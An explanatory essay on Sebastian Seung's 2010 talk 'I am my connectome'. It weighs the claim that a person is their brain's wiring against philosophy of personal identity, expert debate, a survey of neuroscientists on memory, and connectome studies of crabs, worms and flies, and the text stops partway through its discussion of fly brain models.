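# Sebastian Seung's talk "I am my connectome" and the claim that a person is their brain's wiring

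## What Seung said in 2010 and how far the talk travelled

*I am my connectome* is a nineteen-minute talk that the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung gave in July 2010 at TEDGlobal, a conference in Oxford. He proposed that a person's memories, and perhaps their personality and intellect too, lie in the pattern of connections between their brain cells. Seung trained as a theoretical physicist at Harvard, switched to neuroscience, and was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he gave the talk. He has been at Princeton University since 2014. *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain* (Cook, 2015) is a New York Times Magazine profile of him.

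A neuron is a cell with long, thin branches that tangle with those of other neurons and carry electrical signals. Some of the points where two neurons touch are synapses, where one neuron passes a signal to the other, typically by releasing a chemical. Synaptic strength is how strongly a signal at a synapse affects the receiving neuron. Neural activity consists of the electrical and chemical signals that pass through neurons from moment to moment.

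A connectome is the complete map of the connections between the neurons of a nervous system. In Cook's interview *Reverse Engineering the Human Brain* (2012), Seung compared it to the route map at the back of an airline magazine, with neurons as the cities and connections as the routes. The word is modelled on "genome", which implies completeness, and in *Connectome* (2012), the book that followed the talk, Seung insisted that it means all of the connections, not just many of them.

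### The chant and the hypothesis

Seung opened by talking about genes and had the audience say together that they were more than their genes. He then asked "What am I?", answered "I am my connectome", and had them repeat that too. Afterwards he teased them for chanting a word that nobody had explained.

When Seung gave the talk, scientists had mapped only one connectome, that of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. It has about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections between them, and the mapping took more than a dozen years of tedious work in the 1970s and 1980s. This part of the talk is now out of date. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* also maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times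 as many neurons as the FlyWire brain.

Seung then moved from the worm to the human brain and asked what its far larger connectome might contain. He said that neuroscientists had speculated since the nineteenth century that the connections between neurons store memories, which he described as "the information that makes you, you". In the next sentence he extended the idea to personality and intellect. He hedged in these two sentences, using "maybe" four times and "perhaps" once. This was still the biggest step in the talk, because it expanded a theory about memory to cover the whole person, and Seung offered no separate evidence for the added part.

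Seung had the audience chant "I am my connectome" so that they would remember it. "I didn't ask you to chant it because it's true," he told them. Nobody knew whether the hypothesis was correct, he said, because nobody had ever had the technology to test it.

Much of the middle of the talk describes that technology. Researchers cut a mouse brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice at high magnification and stack the pictures into a three-dimensional image. They then colour in each neuron in every slice, find the synapses and note which two neurons meet at each one. The block of tissue that Seung showed was six microns on a side, which is big enough to hold only the smallest fragments of a neuron's branches. Seung said that a whole human connectome would take "the work of generations", but that partial connectomes of tiny pieces of mouse and human brain would be enough for the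 first tests.

### The comparison with the genome

Seung said that a human connectome has a million times more connections than the genome has letters. His own figures give a ratio of about 330,000, which becomes a million only when rounded to the nearest power of ten. He put the brain at 100 billion neurons with 10,000 times as many connections, or 10¹⁵, and in his book he put the genome at three billion letters.

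Current estimates lower the ratio further. Carroll (2026), in *Sergiu Pasca on What We Can Learn from Artificial Brain Organoids*, puts the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion, and a speaker at an event hosted by OpenAI said each neuron has several thousand synaptic connections. At 5,000 connections per neuron, the total is 4.3 × 10¹⁴, or about 143,000 for every letter of the genome. Cook uses a total of 100 trillion connections, a tenth of the number in the talk, which lowers the ratio to about 33,000. By these estimates, Seung's figure of one million is too high by a factor of about 7 to 30.

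Some listeners took away a different quantity. Blogging from the conference, Zuckerman (2010) wrote in *TEDGlobal* that the connectome holds more than a million times as much information as the genome. This version is more defensible. A letter from a four-letter alphabet carries 2 bits, whereas picking out one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37. The connectome would therefore hold about six million times as much information as the genome on Seung's count of connections, and about 600,000 times as much on Cook's. Both ratios are generous, since they treat every neuron in the brain as an equally likely partner for every other.

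On any of these figures, the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one, so something else must determine the details. Seung proposed that experience does. He told Szalavitz in *Q&A with Sebastian Seung*, an interview for Time, that genes supply a rough draft of the connectome and experience refines it. The genome's limited size is consistent with memories being stored in the wiring, but it doesn't show that they are, because chance events during growth would also produce connections that no gene specifies.

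### The stream and its bed

Seung then argued that the hypothesis deserved to be taken seriously. A person's identity changes slowly over a lifetime, he said, and so does a connectome. Neurons grow new branches and lose old ones, and synapses appear, disappear, swell and shrink. (He evidently meant the connectome to include synaptic strength, at least as far as synapse size reveals it; in the book he lists "reweighting", the strengthening and weakening of connections, among the ways a connectome changes.) Genes direct some of these changes, but so does neural activity. Since neural activity encodes thoughts, feelings and perceptions, experience must be able to alter the connectome, which is why even identical twins have different ones.

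Seung next showed a photograph of a stream. He said that people who look at such a picture see the water and forget the bed, the groove in the earth that steers it. He compared neural activity to the water, which is always moving, and the connectome to the bed, because connections determine the pathways along which activity flows. Over long periods the water also reshapes the bed, as neural activity changes connections. If neural activity is the physical basis of thoughts and feelings, he added, then it is the water in the stream of consciousness, and the connectome is the bed. The phrase "stream of consciousness" comes from the psychologist William James. In a passage from Seung's book, quoted in The Marginalian's *Connectome* (2012), Seung complained that James had overlooked the bed.

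Seung uses the metaphor to explain how a person can change mood within an hour, or fall asleep and wake up, and still be the same person with the same childhood memories. Neural activity changes too fast to account for this continuity. The genome is fixed at conception, so it cannot take up anything that happens afterwards. A connectome changes slowly, so it can provide continuity while still being shaped by experience. In the book, Seung develops this contrast into an account of two selves, one fast-changing and one stable.

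By the time Cook profiled him, Seung had a case to illustrate the metaphor. In May 1999 Anna Bagenholm, a young doctor skiing in Norway, fell through the ice of a stream and was under it for more than an hour. Her heart stopped and her body temperature fell to 57 degrees Fahrenheit (14 °C). Doctors revived her, and months later she was back at work and skiing again. In Seung's metaphor, her neural activity was the water, which had almost stopped, and her connectome was the streambed, which survived.

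The case is good evidence that memories do not depend on uninterrupted activity, but much weaker evidence that they depend on connections in particular. The cold also preserved everything else in her neurons, including the kinds, numbers and chemical modifications of their molecules, most of which a wiring map does not record. The argument from pace has the same gap, since anything in the brain that changes slowly would fit the puzzle. When Szalavitz asked about the pattern that holds memories, Seung replied that "nobody really knows" whether a memory that lasts twenty years rests on connections that last twenty years. He suggested that an overall pattern might persist while the individual connections come and go.

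### Three claims in one slogan

"I am my connectome" runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The storage claim is that memories are stored in the connections between neurons. Seung began from this old speculation, and most of the talk is about it.

The determination claim is that the connections fix what activity a nervous system can produce. Seung introduced it with his stream bed metaphor, and his wording there was fairly modest. Saying that connections determine the pathways of activity is like saying that a road network determines where cars can go. The same roads carry very different traffic at three in the morning and at rush hour, and a road map does not show which junctions are closed today. For the full determination claim to hold, the connections would have to determine much more than the possible routes.

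The identity claim is that a person's connectome makes them who they are. The slogan is stronger than Seung's own explanation of it. He told Szalavitz that it was "shorthand" for the notion that a pattern of connections somehow encodes all of a person's characteristics. That is a claim about where the characteristics are recorded. Someone could accept it and still deny that the record is the person, just as one can accept that a score contains every note of a sonata without thinking that the score is the music.

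Support for one claim does not necessarily support another. Connections could store memories even if the brain's chemistry also strongly influenced what neurons do at any given moment. The storage claim would then be true and the determination claim false. The identity claim requires the storage claim, its extension to personality and intellect, and a philosophical view about what a person is.

### Two proposed tests

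Seung wanted to start with the memory of a long sequence of movements, such as a pianist's memory of a Beethoven sonata. According to another theory from the nineteenth century, the brain stores such a sequence as a chain of synaptic connections, in which each group of neurons excites the next, like falling dominoes. The chain would be hard to spot in a real connectome because its neurons would be scrambled, so a computer would have to sort them by their connections to find their order. If the theory is right, the neurons should fire in that order when the brain recalls the sequence.

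In the abstract of his 2009 paper in the journal Neuron, which Integral Options' *TED Global 2010* (2010) reposted, Seung had already called decoding memories the "most exciting prospect" of mapping every connection in one specimen. Using birdsong as an example, he told Szalavitz that a researcher should be able to work out from the wiring of one area of a bird's brain how the neurons fire when the bird recalls its song.

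The test is fair because the prediction comes from the wiring alone and a recording of activity can contradict it. Success would support the storage claim for one kind of memory. It would also give some support to the determination claim, since researchers would have predicted activity from wiring. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the brain might store sequences in its connections in some form other than a chain.

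The other proposal came from what Seung called the hypothesis's "most extreme implication". He argued that anyone who believes "I am my connectome" must also accept that death is the destruction of the connectome. This led him to cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that a future civilisation will revive them, which he said cost $100,000. He would neither ridicule nor endorse its customers. He proposed instead that researchers try to find the connectome of a frozen brain, to learn whether the damage from dying and freezing had erased the connections. If it had, no future technology could recover the memories, and resurrection "might succeed for the body, but not for the mind". If the connections were intact, the claims of cryonics would be harder to ridicule.

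This makes sense as a test of cryonics, but not of "I am my connectome", because it assumes that hypothesis is true. Examining the connectome of a frozen brain would show whether wiring can survive freezing, but not whether the wiring is the person. So neither of Seung's experiments tests the identity claim.

### The audience, the book and Memazing

TED has counted at least 1,284,294 views of Seung's talk. An earlier count, from some time after February 2012, was more than 400,000. It appears in *Sebastian Seung*, an undated profile on the wiki of Eyewire, the online game in which volunteers help his laboratory trace neurons.

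That February Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published the book, which applies the slogan to the reader: "You are more than your genes. You are your connectome." In the introduction Seung is cautious, as he was in the talk, and admits that neuroscientists still do not know whether the theory is true. The Wall Street Journal later named the book one of the ten best nonfiction books of the year. Time and Scientific American interviewed Seung, and public radio covered the book in GBH's *The Man Working to Reverse Engineer Your Brain* (2012). Reviewers were already arguing about how much a wiring map leaves out.

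Some reports left out Seung's caution. Wired UK's conference report, which Integral Options reposted, said there was evidence that the connectome disappears rapidly after death. In TED's transcript, Seung mentions damage but says its extent still has to be found out. Medical Xpress (2012) reported him as saying, without qualification, that the connectome shapes who we are even more than the genome does. Cook's profile called the connectome the brain's "permanent record" of a person's memories and personality, which is hard to reconcile with Seung's comparison of it to a stream bed that the water keeps reshaping.

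In December 2025, Vance (2025) broke the news of Seung's start-up, Memazing, in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain*. The company aims to build digital brains from maps of animal brains, according to the description of a podcast episode with Seung, Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025). The description lists more energy-efficient artificial intelligence as one possible result and, much further off, emulations of human brains and perhaps uploaded minds. It does not cover whether Seung still holds his 2010 hypothesis.

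He had once been unenthusiastic about this kind of project. In *The Age of Connectome*, a Scientific American interview about the book, he said he did not know whether simulating a brain from its connectome would be possible. He called simulation "a lot harder than people think" and said its enthusiasts were more obsessed with science fiction than with science. The determination claim now matters in practice to Memazing, because the less an animal's connections determine its neural activity, the more the company's engineers will have to measure or guess before a digital brain behaves like the original.

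## Arguments and expert opinion on whether a person is a wiring pattern

Seung never set out "I am my connectome" as a formal argument, but the talk contains the pieces of one. They run roughly as follows:

1. The connections between a person's neurons encode their memories, personality and intellect, and nothing else does.
2. Being the same person over time consists in keeping those memories and traits (the survival premise).
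3. So a person lasts exactly as long as their connectome does, and death is its destruction.

Seung's argument depends on memories being stored only in the brain's wiring, though he didn't say so. If molecules inside the neurons held a second record of the same memories, a person could survive the loss of their wiring.

Experiments can in principle show whether connections between neurons encode memories, but not whether a person survives losing those connections. Suppose a patient loses every memory and changes completely in character, and neuroscientists identify exactly which synapses are gone. They still wouldn't know whether this is the same person after a terrible injury or whether that person has ceased to exist.

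The survival premise is an old philosophical view. John Locke argued in the 1690s that being the same person over time depends on consciousness of past actions, so if a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the prince would move with it. Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known modern form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Animalists such as Eric Olson reject it, holding that a person is a living human organism, which can survive the loss of every memory. Seung assumed the premise when he called memories the information that makes you, you.

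Even if both premises are true, they show only that a person depends on their connectome, not that the person is the connectome. Seung makes a similar jump in the introduction to the book, where he proposes that "minds differ because connectomes differ" and then restates this "more simply" as "You are your connectome." The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as two cars may perform differently because their engines differ without either car being its engine.

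### A changed connectome and a copied one

A person's connectome changes from day to day. If being the same person required having the same connectome, a woman of 80 would not be the person she was at 8, or even the person she was yesterday.

Thomas Reid raised a similar problem for Locke's view in the eighteenth century. He imagined an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, although the young officer remembered the flogging. On Locke's account, the officer is the same person as both the boy and the general, but the boy and the general are different people. Parfit answered that two stages of a life belong to one person if a chain of overlapping strong connections joins them. Two stages are strongly connected if they share at least half as many memories, intentions, traits and other direct links as normally hold from one day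 to the next. A defender of the connectome can borrow this answer, because each day's wiring differs little from the previous day's and grows out of it.

The borrowed answer has a weakness, because a chain of small steps can add up to any amount of change. Alzheimer's disease destroys synapses gradually, so each day's connectome may closely resemble the last until hardly any of the memories remain. By the chain test the patient is still the same person, although most of what matters under the survival premise is gone. Parfit could reply that direct connections matter too, and that they come in degrees. That position is coherent, but it means death is no longer a single event that either has or hasn't happened to a connectome.

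Copying raises another problem for the claim. Suppose a machine scans the woman and builds an exact copy of her, with the same connectome. One can catch a cold while the other stays well, so they are two people. If a person were their connectome, they would be the same person. Their experiences will soon make their connectomes diverge, but that doesn't solve the problem, because they were already two people before then.

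A defender can reply in several ways:

- The person is the particular wiring in one skull, and the copy has wiring of her own. This is consistent, but a scan can then no longer save anyone's life.
- Continuity preserves a person only if there is a single continuer. Bernard Williams objected to views of this kind that whether someone survives shouldn't depend on whether somebody else exists elsewhere.
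- Two people were there all along, sharing one body until the copying. David Lewis defended this way of counting.
- Identity is not what matters in survival. This was Parfit's own conclusion, and on it each copy has everything the original had reason to care about.

Parfit's reply suits Seung's hypothesis best because the connectome stays important whatever happens to the copies. But accepting that reply means giving up the slogan's claim that a person is their connectome.

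Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*, an article about Seung's book, described his central question as whether a full record of someone's connections and how they change would leave "a copy of you". A defender of uploading must also show that the copy is the original person. In the book, Seung considers whether a simulation could pass for the original to outsiders, and whether it would feel to itself like the same person. Two simulations made from one brain could both pass these tests, so neither test can establish that either simulation is the original person. When the magazine asked whether such technology would ever arrive, Seung declined to guess, calling such questions "purely matters of opinion".

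### Two selves and a missed coffee

Seung's book describes two selves. In the passage The Marginalian quotes, the fast-changing self gets angry and cheers up, and thinks about the meaning of life and then about household chores. Seung ties this self to neural activity and consciousness. The other self keeps its childhood memories for a lifetime, has a largely constant personality and continues to exist during sleep. He means this stable self when he says "you are your connectome". In the Scientific American interview *The Age of Connectome*, he illustrated the difference with the joke "I quit smoking every day." Putting down a cigarette is a change in activity, whereas giving up for life probably takes a change in the connectome.

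An objection from the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin seems to ignore this division. In *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021), he writes that if the connectome makes him who he is, then "skipping morning coffee makes me who I am not". He doesn't explain his reasoning, but presumably he means that caffeine changes how his brain works within an hour but leaves nearly all of its wiring unchanged. If he isn't himself without coffee, something besides wiring helps make him who he is.

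Seung's distinction explains the effect of going without coffee fairly well. A man who hasn't had his coffee is out of sorts only in his fast-changing self, and he still has the same childhood memories, friends and opinions.

But this distinction limits the claim considerably, because it assigns thinking, feeling and being awake to a self that is not the connectome. It also implies that a dead brain in chemical fixative, with its wiring intact, still contains the stable self, so its owner is not yet dead. An untreated thyroid disorder can make someone anxious and irritable for years. Such a change is slow and outlasts sleep, so it belongs to the stable self as Seung describes it, but a wiring map would miss it if the disorder acts mainly through chemistry.

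Gomez-Marin also insists that having a brain differs from being one. Brains are part of bodies, which live in environments that mean something to them, and hormones, muscles and gut microbes influence brain activity too. He asks sarcastically whether science will also need a "bodyome" and a "worldome". The argument succeeds against the literal slogan, because a person can be married or owe money and a wiring diagram can't, but it is much weaker against the view that a person goes wherever their connectome goes. Gomez-Marin mentions brain transplants as an example of the thinking he opposes, but they are a difficult case for him. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body and the patient woke with her memories, few of her friends would think she was still in her old body.

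### What counts as the connectome

Much of the disagreement depends on how much detail the word "connectome" covers.

The claim that a person is their connectome is almost certainly false if "connectome" means only a list of which neurons connect to which. Two nervous systems could match on such a list and behave in opposite ways, because it doesn't show whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. The original map of the worm *C. elegans* lacked this information. Adding it, along with the strength of each synapse, removes that problem. The claim is still risky because it implies that nothing that makes someone who they are depends on the internal properties of individual neurons.

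In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from his book, Seung revises the slogan to "You are your connectome plus models of neuron types". A type is a class of neurons with similar shapes and electrical behaviour, and a model describes how neurons of that type respond to their inputs. Seung assumes that all neurons of one type behave alike in every normal brain. The same models would then apply to everyone, and only the connectome would be unique to a person.

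He also argues that the models contain far less information than the connectome, because there are far fewer types than neurons. The worm's neurons fall into about 100 types, with about three neurons each, and Seung admits that "You are your connectome" would be a "terrible approximation" for the worm. If the human brain had 5,000 types, each would average about 17 million neurons. His argument depends on the assumption that neurons of the same type can share a model. But experience may also change how readily an individual neuron fires, by altering its ion channels, the pores through which electrical charge enters and leaves. Such changes would be personal information that neither the wiring nor a shared model contains.

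One could also add those details and the kinds and positions of the molecules in every cell. That would make the claim much safer, but it would then mean little more than "you are your brain". Kriegeskorte (2012), reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, supposes that his readers may already accept that. He writes that Seung's claim is stronger because it suggests that the dynamics inside each neuron, and chemicals that diffuse outside synapses, may not be essential to personality and consciousness.

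In the excerpt that Scientific American published, Seung wrote that it might be necessary to reject "You are your connectome" and retreat to "You are your brain" if signals that bypass synapses turned out to be critical to brain function. He added that the weaker statement would be much harder to use as a basis for uploading, since a simulation might then have to include every atom.

### The debate with Anthony Movshon

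On 2 April 2012, two months after the book came out, Seung debated Anthony Movshon, director of New York University's Center for Neural Science, at Columbia University. The question was "Does the brain's wiring make us who we are?", according to Zimmer (2012), in *The Great Brain Debate*. Carl Zimmer and the radio host Robert Krulwich moderated. Movshon said he had nothing against gathering information, but "I just don't think the connectome is the way to do it."

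Hutton reports Movshon's main objections in *Brain Brawl*, a recap of the evening. One was about scale. A connectome records individual synapses in one animal, but Movshon thought the big questions needed an intermediate level of description, made up of the statistical patterns of wiring and activity that different brains share. He may well be right about how to explain vision, but the objection has little force against the identity claim. That claim is about what distinguishes one person from another, which statistics common to everyone leave out.

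Movshon also argued that knowing what a brain is made of doesn't reveal what it computes. According to the blog post *Anthony Movshon's opening points on the contra side*, he compared the brain to a computer and said that someone could analyse a microprocessor in the finest detail without learning which operating system it was running. A computer keeps its operating system in memory, separately from the processor's layout. The comparison assumes that a brain's memory is also separate from its wiring, but on Seung's hypothesis the synapses are the memory. Even if nobody could work out a brain's computations from its wiring, the wiring might still determine them.

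The objection most relevant to the storage claim came from Movshon. He cited work by the neuroscientist Todd Sacktor suggesting that molecular switches in neurons and at synapses help maintain memories, and said that connectomics would not reveal these switches.

NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), written by a blogger who watched the debate's livestream, says that Seung "set the tone" by pulling back from his earlier claims about human identity and immortality. Near the end, he said that all he wanted to do was map some connections. Hutton took this as a joke distinguishing Seung's aims from a rival's promise to simulate a whole human brain within ten years, and reports that Seung hoped to map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain in his lifetime. Seung's modesty meant that the question on the poster got little discussion, but it didn't amount to a retraction.

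Seung said that the worm was a difficult case because its neurons are hard to record from. According to NeuroDojo, the moderator, Zimmer, pointed out that this wouldn't matter if the hypothesis were true. Zimmer was right about the slogan, because if wiring alone determined activity, nobody would need the recordings. Seung avoids the objection in his book by conceding that wiring alone is not enough. His revised version also relies on models of neuron types, and building those requires recordings.

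Movshon maintained his position in a 2016 debate with Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Society. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Connectomics* (2016) includes his statement that knowledge of form alone is "neither necessary nor sufficient to understand brain function". He made an exception for special cases like the retina, where researchers already understand what the circuit does. Helmstaedter replied that experiments on brain activity had decisively refuted few of the many theories of how the cortex computes, perhaps because connectomes were missing. He expected the argument to last until someone measured them.

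### What neuroscientists believe about memory

In a 2016 review, Poo and colleagues wrote of "a clear consensus" that specific groups of synapses hold the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie tested that claim by surveying neuroscientists. Between August and October 2024, they emailed researchers who had published on engrams and people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Responses came from 33 of 273 working addresses in the engram group (12.1%) and 279 of 3,830 in the COSYNE group (7.3%). Of the 312 respondents, 230 answered every mandatory question.

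On one survey item, 70.5% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the structural basis of long-term memories consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". That is a solid majority, though hardly a consensus, for the claim that the connectome stores memories, provided the connectome is defined to include synaptic strengths. The question began by citing neuroscientists who held this view, which may have increased agreement.

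Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether it would be possible in theory to read at least one specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of an animal's whole brain. The snapshot included individual biomolecules, so it held far more than a wiring map. That possibility looks easier to accept than the claim that memories lie mainly in connections and their strengths, but support was lower, with 45.6% agreeing and 32.1% disagreeing. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them agreed with the claim about connections but not with the one about the snapshot.

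These answers needn't conflict, because a brain could store memories in a form that nobody can read. When asked what else might be needed to read memories, 46.5% of respondents chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Neuroscientists may also mean different things by "storage". According to The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, molecular neuroscientists think of it as a set of strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists think of it as information represented in the computations of circuits.

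The survey also covered aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain chemically before cooling it for storage. Respondents estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved this way would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few neuroscientists may be undecided. The engram researchers had a lower median than the COSYNE group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents tended to expect their colleagues to give estimates close to their own, so many may not realise how divided their field is.

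The survey is good evidence that experts disagree about the level of detail at which the brain stores memories, but it can't show who is right. More than 87% of those invited in each group didn't respond, and those who did may have had unusually strong views, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. Some respondents who agreed that memories lie mainly in connections added comments such as "wild speculation". The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Kendziorra works with the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports cryonics, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for the abolition of death.

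The online post *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* argues from the results that modern techniques may well be good enough to preserve identity. That conclusion depends on the survival premise, which none of the reported questions asked about. Respondents did estimate the chance that a digital emulation built from an animal's preserved brain could reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour, and their median answer was 40%. Someone could answer 90% and still believe that a human emulation would be a new person with a dead person's memories.

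## What known wiring diagrams reveal about brain activity

The determination claim, that the connections fix what activity a nervous system can produce, is the easiest of the three to test. Neuroscientists have complete or nearly complete wiring diagrams for a few animals, so they can work out what a diagram predicts and then record what the neurons do. A rough equation lists what such a prediction needs:

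A(t + 1) = F[A(t), W, M(t), E, I(t)]

A is the activity of all the neurons, now and one moment later. W is the connections and their strengths. M stands for neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once. E is the neurons' own electrical properties, which depend largely on their ion channels. I is the input arriving at that moment from the senses and the body. F is the rule that combines them. *Multilayer adaptive networks in neuronal processing* (Hernández and Amigó, 2018) describes a fuller version, in which neuromodulators both act on the neurons and alter the strengths in W.

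A connectome records only part of W. Electron microscope images show which neurons meet, how many synapses they share and how large those synapses are. Researchers estimate the strength of a connection from these features, and usually have to infer from the neuron's chemistry whether a synapse excites or inhibits. They can easily miss gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. The images contain only hints about E, and they leave out M, I and the activity.

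A wiring diagram doesn't have to include the brain's input or current activity, so their absence isn't a fair objection to Seung. The determination claim is seriously weakened only if neuromodulators and neurons' electrical properties matter a great deal.

For example, a single neuron might have a connection back onto itself that makes its activity at each step 0.8 times what it was. After ten steps, only about a tenth of the activity is left (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If a neuromodulator raises the neuron's gain, meaning its response to a given input, by half, the connection's effective strength becomes 1.2 and the activity grows about sixfold in ten steps (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), though a real neuron would level off at some point. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. It doesn't even fix the range of possible activity, because the activity can grow only if the neuron has receptors for that neuromodulator,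 and a connectome doesn't record them.

### The stomachs of crabs and lobsters

In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the muscles of the stomach. It produces a fast rhythm for filtering food and a slower, intermittent one for chewing it. According to *Women in Neuroscience*, when Eve Marder, now at Brandeis University, began to study this circuit, most neuroscientists assumed that a circuit's connections produced one predictable output pattern.

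Marder and others found that the same wiring produces different rhythms depending on which chemicals are present. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* reports that more than 30 substances modulate the ganglion. *Dopamine*, a review of that chemical's effects on movement circuits, reports that dopamine alone changes several of the neurons' ion currents, the strength of their synapses and the part of the axon where electrical spikes begin. Some synapses that are visible in the anatomy have no effect under one set of chemicals and become strong under another. Some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other. Marder concluded in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that the connectome provides "a minimal structure" and that neuromodulators build the working circuits on top of it.

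Neurons' electrical properties also affect their activity. In 1996 Marder and two colleagues used a computer to imitate an inhibitory synapse in each direction between two neurons from the ganglion that do not normally connect. The two neurons fired in alternation. Their tempo changed dramatically when the researchers adjusted the strength of the artificial synapses, and also when they adjusted only a single membrane current in one neuron. A diagram showing that two neurons inhibit each other is therefore not enough to predict their tempo.

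In 2012 the biologist Zen Faulkes drew on this research to answer Seung's comparison of the connectome to a stream bed. He wrote that the same bed can carry a trickle one day and a flash flood the next, and that neuromodulation is a bit like a dam partway along. This is a good reply, though the dam comparison is if anything too mild. A dam only controls how much water gets through, while neuromodulators in the crab's stomach also change which neurons take part in which rhythm.

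Faulkes accepted that wiring explains some behaviours well. For example, the main synapse between a few critical neurons accounts for the escape responses of fish and crayfish. But researchers had chosen to study escape because it was unusual. It was very fast, nearly identical every time, and run by neurons dedicated to that one task.

### A worm with a complete diagram

Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University made a similar argument about the worm *C. elegans* in *Beyond the connectome* (2012). She argued that a wiring map contains several circuits, some active and some latent, so there is no single way to read it. The worm's neurons are so densely connected that a signal can get from almost any neuron to almost any other in three synapses.

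The worm's response to touch illustrates the difficulty. A worm speeds up when something touches its tail. The sensory neurons responsible make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Martin Chalfie and colleagues found in 1985, by killing neurons with a laser, that only one of those classes is essential, and four of the 31 synapses lead to it. For a touch on the head, two of 58 synapses matter. The diagram helped the researchers decide which neurons to kill, but they couldn't have identified the important connections by counting synapses.

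Another circuit supports opposite behaviours. Sensory neurons called ADL drive a worm away from a pheromone through their chemical synapses, but promote gathering with other worms through their gap junctions. NPR-1, a receptor for neuropeptides, can silence the gap-junction route. Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids that many neurons release as neuromodulators.

NPR-1 also affects a lasting trait. Some wild strains of the worm feed in groups and others feed alone, and in 1998 Mario de Bono and Bargmann traced the difference to a single amino acid in this receptor. No wiring diagram would show that amino acid. Both kinds of worm are normal, so the finding is a problem for Seung's revised slogan, which depends on neurons of one type behaving alike in every normal brain.

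Two maps of the worm's chemical signals indicate how much communication bypasses the wiring. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps signaling by monoamines, the group of neuromodulators that includes dopamine and serotonin, by matching the neurons that release each monoamine with the neurons that carry its receptors. Only 18 of the worm's 302 neurons release monoamines, but they have 1,940 possible links to other neurons, and 96% of those links are between neurons with no synapse or gap junction connecting them.

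The neuropeptide network is far denser. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, combined gene-expression data with laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. Even when they allowed signals only between neurons whose branches share a nerve bundle, more than a third of all possible links were present, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs with a peptide link also have a synapse. The two networks overlap more than that figure suggests, since the same numbers imply that about two thirds of the pairs with a synapse also have a peptide link. Both maps show only where signals could travel, because neither group recorded any signals.

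Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did record them. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 awake but immobilised worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 of these pairs (6%) had a functional connection, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, whether directly or through neurons in between.

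They then compared these responses with a simulation based on the connectome, which took the strength of each connection from the anatomy and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Directly wired pairs of neurons were more likely than others to have a functional connection, and pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But many directly wired pairs had no functional connection, and some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response. The simulation's R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was below zero, which means it did worse than using one average value for every pair.

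Randi and colleagues tested whether wrong connection strengths explained the simulation's poor match with their data. They chose the strengths and signs that fit the data best, without adding any wires, and the fit improved but stayed poor. They also tested 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release neuropeptides and monoamines outside synapses. Activity in these worms matched the wiring somewhat better, which suggests that such signals cause part of the mismatch. In normal worms, stimulating a neuron called RID activated three types of neuron it has no direct connection to. Those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

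This is the best direct evidence against the determination claim, though it has weaknesses. The engineered worms crawled at less than a fifth of the normal speed even before the researchers immobilised them. The simulation's assumptions about timing and other properties could be wrong. The anatomy also came from other worms, so some of the mismatch may reflect individual differences in wiring, which would not count against the claim.

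Seung would retreat to "You are your brain" if signals that bypass synapses proved critical, and in the worm they appear to be. The worm result may not carry over to people, because neuropeptides have to diffuse to their targets, and Randi and colleagues point out that a larger brain might limit how fast and how far they act.

### Fly models that make correct predictions

The best evidence for the determination claim comes from fruit flies. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire connectome. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold, and all of them share the same simple electrical properties. The researchers predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and they left out neuromodulation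 entirely. The model's only free parameter is the size of the voltage change that a single synapse causes.

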